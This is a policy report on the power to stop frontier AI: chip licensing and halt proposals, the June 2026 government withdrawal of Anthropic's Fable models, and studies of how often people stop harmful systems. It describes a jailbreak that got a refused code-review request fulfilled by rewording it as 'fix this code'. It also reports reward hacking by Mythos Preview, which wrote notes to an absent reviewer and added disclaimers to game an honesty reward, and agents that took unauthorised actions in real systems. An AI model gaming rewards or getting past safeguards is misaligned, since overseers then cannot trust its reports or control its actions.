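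Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could extend to destroying data centres, which might start a war. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable the chips it covers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept developing weapons despite sanctions.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

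*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a shorter proposal that concentrates on hardware, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily prevent training above a set amount of computation. The paper doesn't settle on a threshold but mentions 10²⁵ operations, a figure that regulatory proposals often use. Experts would revise the threshold as methods improved. The system would combine controls inside chips, a register of who holds the chips, and limits on chip exports or production.

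Its most distinctive part is offline licensing. A regulator licenses each chip for a set number of operations, and the chip counts down as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip shuts down or slows severely until the owner obtains a new licence. The regulator can deliver the licence on a physical device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate after purchase, which suggests that the basic idea is practical.

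A regulator can stop a machine that needs a renewable licence by not renewing it, whereas an ordinary kill switch needs a command to reach the machine. But if each licence covers 30 days of full use, a chip in constant use could run for up to 30 days after the regulator decides to stop renewing. Daily licences would shorten the delay, but a fault in the licensing system could then shut down useful services within a day.

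Al Ramiah and colleagues think companies could add licensing to existing chips within a year through firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Well-funded owners might tamper with this version or forge licences. A stronger version would seal each chip in a box with a second processor that checks its work, but would take several years to develop. Scher and colleagues leave open the option of licences that need several countries' approval, and of kill switches that would let the US and China shut down each other's clusters.

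### Could a worldwide halt work?

The best argument that a worldwide halt could work is that so few companies supply new chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) find no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres. They rate controls built into chips as far less ready, without even working prototypes. They also consider halting AI chip production, since rivals can easily check whether a factory is running.

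Existing chips are harder to control. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They argue that a large hidden cluster would still need electricity and staff, some of whom might report it. But its owner could divide the chips among many small sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training across separate groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity, with similar results. Slow connections between sites would do little to stop such a training run, and banning further research can't remove a method people already know.

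Released weights are also a problem for the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and published the weights of many of them. The treaty would let people run these models but not retrain them on a large scale. This made sense if the models weren't dangerous. Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, so monitors could concentrate on preventing new training. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help casts doubt on that assumption. Monitors might now also have to check how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. The finding weakens their draft but supports their warning that a halt gets harder the longer governments wait.

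Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, doubts that rivals could verify a halt. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that inspectors can examine a nuclear site, but AI depends on data, methods, chips and talent spread across the world economy. He points out that within a year of tighter US export controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei. He prefers rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

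MIRI's researchers can answer that inspectors don't need to control all four inputs if they can count the chips. This is convincing for large data centres, but less so for small ones. Scher also argues that a country has a reason not to build a misaligned superintelligence, because its own people would die along with everyone else. That could make a halt more stable than nuclear disarmament, but only if leaders accept the argument. Those who see AI mainly as a source of power will worry more about giving the lead to China or the United States. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, but concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one.

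### Legislation and diplomacy in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill on 23 September, the week of Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. Work on the most advanced permitted systems would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules, and those systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in the outgoing Congress.

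The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban might cover models already in use, depending on how the department interpreted that phrase. The pause would apply only in the United States, but the new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

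At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A worldwide halt would need such methods, but Guterres did not call for a halt.

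Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the US, China, Google or Meta. Without the US and China, the signatories could not carry out the kind of halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

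Governments could begin some of the work without a treaty. Barnett and colleagues want international chip tracking to start soon, because tracking will get harder as chips spread. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would take another two to five years to develop ideal chip controls that could withstand tampering by a capable state. A government that waited for a crisis before funding these controls would probably have to rely on inspectors instead.

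## The case against strong stop powers, and the government stops of 2026

A power to halt AI development, or even one company's model, can do damage if misused. Opponents argue that officials could use it to protect large companies or punish ones they dislike, that people would lose useful tools, and that the United States could lose its lead over China. They had to argue mostly from hypothetical cases until June 2026, when the Commerce Department gave both sides a real one by forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

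### The opponents' arguments

President Trump sees tighter safety rules as a threat to America's lead over China. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September, he replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. If leadership in AI brings lasting military and economic power, even a well-designed stop is risky, because the country that slows down may never catch up. But his administration ordered the June withdrawal, so he evidently doesn't object to every use of stop powers.

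David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is more worried about start-ups. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that he called Dario Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture". He wrote that its costs are fixed, so a big lab with one family of models can afford them, but a business building many small custom models can't. If audits and shutdown rules cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $40 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. The smaller company might close even if no one ever ordered it to stop a model.

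Sacks's worry applies less to SB 27 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, because their main burdens fall only on very large developers. It is more convincing where officials have wide discretion. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post on the blog thezvi, cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who compares an approval process without standards to a beauty contest in which companies compete to please the regulator. A company with a large Washington office would have an advantage whatever the size threshold.

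Klaassen and Frazier object more narrowly that legislators' plans for kill switches are vague. Better drafting could fix that, but it would not resolve Trump's concern about speed or Sacks's concern about fixed costs.

Security specialists also object that compulsory switches in AI agents would threaten critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill to a 1990s US plan for encryption chips with built-in government access, which the government abandoned after a researcher found a flaw. The article argues that if hospitals and power companies relied on AI agents with these switches, anyone who stole the means of switching them off could cause the kind of outage the switches were supposed to prevent.

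The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. A switch that depended on those servers would no longer work, and until then it would have been a constant target for thieves. This is a good argument against building a remote switch into every product. It is a weaker argument against ordering a developer to cut off access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can already do that.

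Stopping a model can also take away a tool that makes people safer. Software companies had used Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of the models withdrawn in June, to find flaws before attackers did. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that, in a single release, the Firefox browser team fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and developers had patched 97 of those flaws, about 6%. Most of the flaws didn't amount to a working attack, and a shortage of people to sort and fix them held up repairs. Losing the model for a few weeks may therefore have slowed repairs less than the number of discoveries suggests, although the model could also have helped write the repairs.

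### Four days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to its trusted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

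The two sides describe Friday differently. Officials told Axios that they spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Digital Today, summarising a Politico report, adds that the administration asked Anthropic to take both models down voluntarily within 24 hours, and that Amodei took the first call after about an hour and a quarter. An Anthropic source told Axios that in a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Both accounts could be true if officials began with a request and set the shorter deadline after Anthropic refused.

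Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

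Since Anthropic couldn't check nationality, the order cut off everyone, which may have been what Lutnick wanted. The Wall Street Journal, as thezvi quotes it, reported that when Amodei told Lutnick that evening that the company couldn't offer the model under such an order, Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

Some officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. They told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order on AI that Trump had signed ten days earlier. But that order set up a voluntary process for testing models, and thezvi points out that the process wasn't due to begin until 31 July. Even so, thezvi thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked and made its case afterwards.

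### The disputed jailbreak

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, publicly described the test after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked the models to review it for security issues. Fable refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and they took several manual steps to turn the result into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work and should never have led to an export control.

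Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the tests on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. If these results are right, people could still get the demonstrated ability from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

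An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. The government's reply is reasonable, because Fable contained the same model as Mythos, and a good enough jailbreak might have given the public much more dangerous abilities than the ones Amazon demonstrated. thezvi compares this to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers. The keepers should worry about the cage even though the bear hasn't hurt anyone.

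Anthropic answers that the jailbreak didn't get that far. The company had deliberately set Fable's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards only for requests within that margin.

thezvi suggests a test that could have settled much of this. Someone would use Amazon's method to attack real code through Fable, and the code would have an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models couldn't. A successful attack would have given the government good grounds for alarm, while a failed one would have made the jailbreak look trivial.

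Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. If Anthropic's summary of their view is accurate, the department's own experts disagreed with the apparent reason for the order.

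Because Lutnick hadn't given a reason for the order, people supplied their own. Nolan (2026) found reports attributing it to Amazon's warning, to general fears about cyberattacks and to unauthorised Chinese access. The last seems to have been a mix-up with a brief incident some weeks earlier. Others suspected a political motive. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) recounts that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and that a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in that dispute in March. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was targeting the company. Nobody has shown that it was, but an unexplained order against a company already fighting the government in court will look political whatever the motive.

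### The legal basis

The Commerce Department didn't publish its order, which was an "is-informed" letter. The department uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

Lutnick cited one legal provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that using these provisions against every foreign person, whatever their country, is unprecedented.

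It isn't clear that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests some legislators think current law doesn't cover it.

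The department could argue that a model's answers can transfer its technology, because a rival can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But Harvard Law Review considers the legal backing uncertain. It notes that export rules don't treat showing a foreigner object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original program. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written three days after the order, found the legal backing plausible but the facts murky.

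No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel it. According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*, the company complained that every day without the model disrupted its product and operations. Legion dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore issue a similar order, and companies still wouldn't know whether it was lawful.

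### The return, and the delay of GPT-5.6

The models came back in stages:

| Date | What happened | Which customers had access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public for Fable 5; selected organisations for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government issued its order | None |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 | Approved US organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
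| 30 June | The government lifted the controls | The same organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public for Fable 5; approved organisations for Mythos 5 |

The model with fewer safeguards returned first, but only to a few known organisations. This makes sense because they are easier to check than the general public. In the second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place.

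Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption to users continued after the order ended. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and more joint research.

This staged, evidence-based return is a useful model for the restart rules that Perez found missing from existing law. But Anthropic had to learn the conditions by negotiating, because Lutnick hadn't published any when he issued the order.

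OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before release and, at the government's request, limited it at first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes them as vetted. OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June, calling it a short-term step, and opened the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. This was probably far less disruptive than withdrawing Fable, because nobody lost a tool they already relied on.

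The request rested on voluntary agreements that began in 2024, so OpenAI had a choice. But the choice wasn't very free, because two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused. Kessler later told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Someone familiar with the June events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

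### What each side can fairly conclude

Supporters of stop powers can point out that Anthropic received a letter and, less than five hours later, withdrew a model it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. The company complied even though it disagreed with almost everything about the order. A released model can therefore be withdrawn if it runs only on computers the developer controls and the developer obeys, although some critics say that nobody can withdraw a model after release. Such an order cannot withdraw downloadable models such as Kimi K2.7.

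Opponents can point to the breadth of the order. Officials were worried about Fable's safeguards, but they also took Mythos away from the organisations using it to defend their systems, and kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from their own company's models. The administration refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to thezvi, which warned that the order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies that had tested Fable's safeguards. The exemptions of 26 June suggest that a narrower order had been possible from the start.

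Opponents of strong stop powers argue that officials used their existing power badly and would probably use a bigger one worse. Supporters blame the lack of rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein as similarly saying that the government has great power over frontier AI but no coherent law for using it. The supporters have the better argument here, because the administration stopped Fable without any new stop law, and defeating the bills in Congress would leave that improvised power in place. But a statute wouldn't change the officials, so its limits would have to work even when the people applying it were hostile to the company.

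### When a stop is worth its cost

A stop is worth ordering when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

chance of harm × chance that the stop works × size of the harm > cost of the stop

Suppose a stop would cost $200 million and the harm would be $10 billion. If the stop is certain to work, the chance of harm must exceed $200 million ÷ $10 billion, or 2%. If it works only half the time, the chance must exceed 4%. The required chance rises quickly as the stop becomes less reliable:

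| Chance that the stop works | Chance of harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% |

As an illustration, if 200 million people each lost a dollar's worth of use, the total cost would be $200 million, which isn't absurd for a case like Fable. A business like Legion would lose far more than a dollar, but many users would switch to another model.

In June, officials thought that a jailbroken Mythos-class model could do enormous harm, so even a small chance of it justified a stop. Anthropic thought this jailbreak had almost no chance of causing serious harm. Its tests on other models are also relevant to whether the stop could work, since an attacker who has lost access to Fable can use Kimi K2.7 instead. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak allowed, the stop had almost no chance of preventing an attack, and no realistic estimate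 of the harm would have justified the stop.

Trump and Sacks mainly dispute the cost. Trump would add the value of the US lead over China, and Sacks would add the loss of start-ups that close or never open. Those who compare kill switches to the Clipper chip would add the risk that someone misuses the switch. If these raised the cost from $200 million to $1 billion, even a perfectly reliable stop would be worth its cost only if the chance of harm were at least 10%.

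The calculation also helps to decide how long a stop should last. Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, so a $200 million cost works out to roughly $10.5 million a day. At that rate, a three-day stop would cost about $32 million, and experts could have run thezvi's test in that time. Harm is also less likely in three days than in 19, so a shorter stop averts less risk and isn't automatically a better bargain. But it lets officials learn whether the danger is real before they impose the rest of the cost.

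### How much of the lead a stop could lose

The claim about China depends partly on how big the lead is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight (downloadable) model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

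In the worst case, Anthropic made no progress while Fable was unavailable and its rivals lost no time. A 19-day stop would then use up about a fifth of a three-month lead, or a tenth of a six-month one. The real loss was surely smaller, because the order restricted access to finished models and didn't halt training, though it did slow some of Anthropic's staff. The lead figures are also based on public models, and American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. A single short stop is therefore not enough to lose the race.

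Trump's worry is much more reasonable for long or repeated stops that apply only to American companies. If such a stop halted all development for three months, it could wipe out the lead that Raschka measured. The proposed waiting periods would reduce the lead less because they let other work continue. Stops can also slow rivals a little. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models, which they can't do if a stop cuts off their access.

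The damage to trust may outlast the stop itself. Thezvi quotes Alex Stamos, a security expert who organised an open letter against the order, telling The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. A customer who fears another sudden order has a reason to keep that backup even after Fable returns. This damage comes from unpredictability, so clear rules could prevent much of it without making stops rarer.

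A short lead also limits the benefits of stopping. If downloadable models reach the same hacking ability in six or seven months, withdrawing an American model gives defenders at most that much extra time. They need that time to fix software, and the June order took away one of their best tools for doing so.

### Limits that answer abuse

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same ability, and what would end the restriction. Two of the signatories, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, also wanted the government to have the power to stop models, and sponsored bills the next month that would grant it.

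An official who orders a stop should have to state the danger, the evidence and the conditions for lifting the order. Some evidence may be too dangerous to publish, since a description of a working jailbreak helps attackers. The official could show that evidence to the developer, a judge and a few independent experts. In June, these requirements would have revealed the dispute over "fix this code" on the first day. If an attack were already under way, the official could act first and give reasons within a day or two.

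Every order should also expire unless the official makes a new finding. Lutnick's order applied until further notice, so the department could have kept it in force by doing nothing. Even the 45-day limit in the July FRONTIER Act is more than twice as long as the public went without Fable. A first period of a week or two would put more pressure on officials to test their evidence.

The order should cover only the model and users that create the danger. A narrower order in June could have suspended public access to Fable and left Mythos with the organisations defending their systems. Developers can make narrow orders easier by keeping verified customers separate from the public. The same standard should apply to every developer whose model has the ability in question, which would make it harder for officials to single out a company they dislike.

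A stop has to be reviewed before it ends. Kessler said that no other department had to approve the letter to Anthropic, and Legion's lawsuit ended before a judge could rule on it. A court hearing within a few days, with technical advice from people outside the department, would give a company a real chance to challenge a mistaken order. Judges would sometimes get technical questions wrong, but officials can too, and at present nobody has to check the officials' decisions.

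Officials could avoid all four limits by asking a company to hold a model back, as they did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had no order to challenge and no expiry date. A law could require officials to put such requests in writing, with reasons and an end date, and to disclose them once the model is public.

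## Do people who can stop a system use that power?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within five hours of a government order that threatened criminal penalties. Trust in company self-restraint depends on whether people stop a system when nobody is forcing them to and they lose something by stopping, which is harder to observe. Perez tried to count how often harmful AI systems get stopped at all, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that a non-profit maintains. As far as he knows, nobody had used it to study stopping before.

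### What stopped harmful systems

The database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it had been possible. Perez settled disagreements between the models with rules he had set beforehand, and decided the disputed cases involving AI agents or physical harm himself.

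He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
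| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Companies' own decisions were the most common kind of stop. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts. But such decisions ended only about 6% of all the incidents, and agencies and courts together stopped more systems than companies did voluntarily.

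The total depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop because the harm was already over. But he records a stop for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car killed a pedestrian. It is hard to see why he treats the two cases differently. Perez reports that if the contested cases were decided the other way, the share without a stop would rise to about 86%.

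### Stops that existed and stops that didn't

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had built the technology or created the legal authority for it. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle.

Only the 340 unused stops count against people's willingness to act. Setting them beside the stops that did happen gives a rough rate of use:

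241 ÷ (241 + 340) ≈ 41%

People used an available stop about two times in five. "Available" is used broadly here and includes legal powers that someone could have invoked as well as switches that someone could have pressed. In three of the 241 cases, the stop happened even though Perez lists it as available but unused (two cases) or not available (one case). Leaving these three out doesn't change the result.

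For the 632 missing stops, Perez recorded whether the gap was legal or technical. It was legal in 506 cases and technical in 126, but the balance varies enormously:

| Type of incident | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
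| System with no autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two ways. COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, is a typical example of a legal gap. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and a court could easily have done without it, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

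Of the 30 technical gaps in the bottom row, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to support any conclusion about AI agents of the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

Perez also found that people stopped autonomous systems more often than others. The rate was 18% for systems with no autonomy, 23% for those assisting a human and 32% for agents, and the pattern held after he accounted for the type of harm. This is mildly encouraging, though he warns that the two models agreed less about autonomy than about what had stopped a system.

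### How much weight the counts can bear

The models' agreement fell as the judgements got harder. Raw agreement can mislead, because two coders will sometimes agree by luck, so Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
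|---|---|---|
| Whether AI was central to the harm | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system | 80% | 0.46 |
| Whether a stop was possible | 60% | 0.32 |

The models agreed 60% of the time on the last judgement, whether a stop was possible. The kappa of 0.32 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 41% of the time, so their agreement was roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do for what stopped the system. That explains less of the low kappa here, because the answers are more spread out. The split between 340 unused stops and 632 missing ones depends on this judgement, so the 41% rate of use could be off by a good deal.

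Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, choosing mostly hard or high-stakes ones, and changed his coding of five.

A more serious problem is that the database collects things that went wrong. Suppose 1,000 AI systems malfunction dangerously, and staff stop 900 of them before anyone gets hurt. Nobody reports those 900. The other 100 cause harm and reach the database, and people stop 20 of them partway through. The database would show a stop rate of 20%, while the true rate would be 92%. Including near misses helps a little, but a stop that prevents all harm rarely makes the news. Because of this bias, which Perez acknowledges, neither the 80% nor the 41% measures how people behave in general.

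The split between legal and technical gaps also depends partly on a coding convention. Perez's rules classified deepfakes and other harmful AI content on platforms as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that worked across borders. Perez also noted in the rules that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Giving that limit more weight would move many cases from legal to technical, mainly in the three types of harm where the legal share looks highest. The convention doesn't affect the count of unused stops.

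### When developers halted their own work

Companies' accounts of their own pauses have the opposite bias, because a company has much more reason to publicise a pause it made than one it considered and rejected. Still, the record for 2026 is much longer than for any earlier year, and it shows that developers will interrupt expensive work.

Most of the evidence comes from two accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers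 the weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | Date of the account | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Staff discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning | Training, from an earlier saved copy | 31 August | Three days of training |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning, for about a month | Testing and repair of existing tasks | 31 August | About a month without changes |
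| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training tasks, for several weeks | Other reinforcement learning | 31 August | No figure |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run; Astra work that failed new security rules | Smaller training runs; Astra work that met the rules | 7 and 18 August | "Great cost and delays"; monitoring equal to about 20% of the computing it covers |
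| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model, for at least six weeks | Sale of existing models | 30 November | Six weeks; more than 100 technical staff moved |

The April freeze stopped changes to training tasks, not training itself, but it was still useful. Anthropic had been producing tasks faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. That spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning.

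Neither company's August account names the person who made these decisions. Anthropic credits its security team with directing the spring security effort, but otherwise both companies mostly write "we". Each company's chief executive has formal authority over development, but a three-day rollback may well have been up to the team running the training. It is therefore hard to tell whether junior staff can stop a run themselves or have to persuade someone above them.

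OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra quickly. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Anthropic took longer to disclose its pause. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Seventeen days later, it disclosed that it had paused some training and testing after its models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The statements are compatible because the pause covered particular tasks and not whole models, but the first statement alone gave the impression that Anthropic had paused nothing.

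### What the pauses say about willingness

None of these was a complete halt. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had sufficient safeguards, but its August restrictions let Astra work continue if it met the stricter security rules. OpenAI could reply that those rules were the safeguards, and that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. Both points are fair, but OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether the Critical level could be ruled out, and Axios reports that it was rewriting the framework at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI was saying it would release Astra "soon" and reserve its strongest hacking abilities for a handful of partners.

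Most of the large pauses also followed an embarrassing failure. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon's hope that companies would pause before any loss of control next time. The February rollback met that standard, since staff acted on odd behaviour in training that had harmed nobody, but it meant losing only three days.

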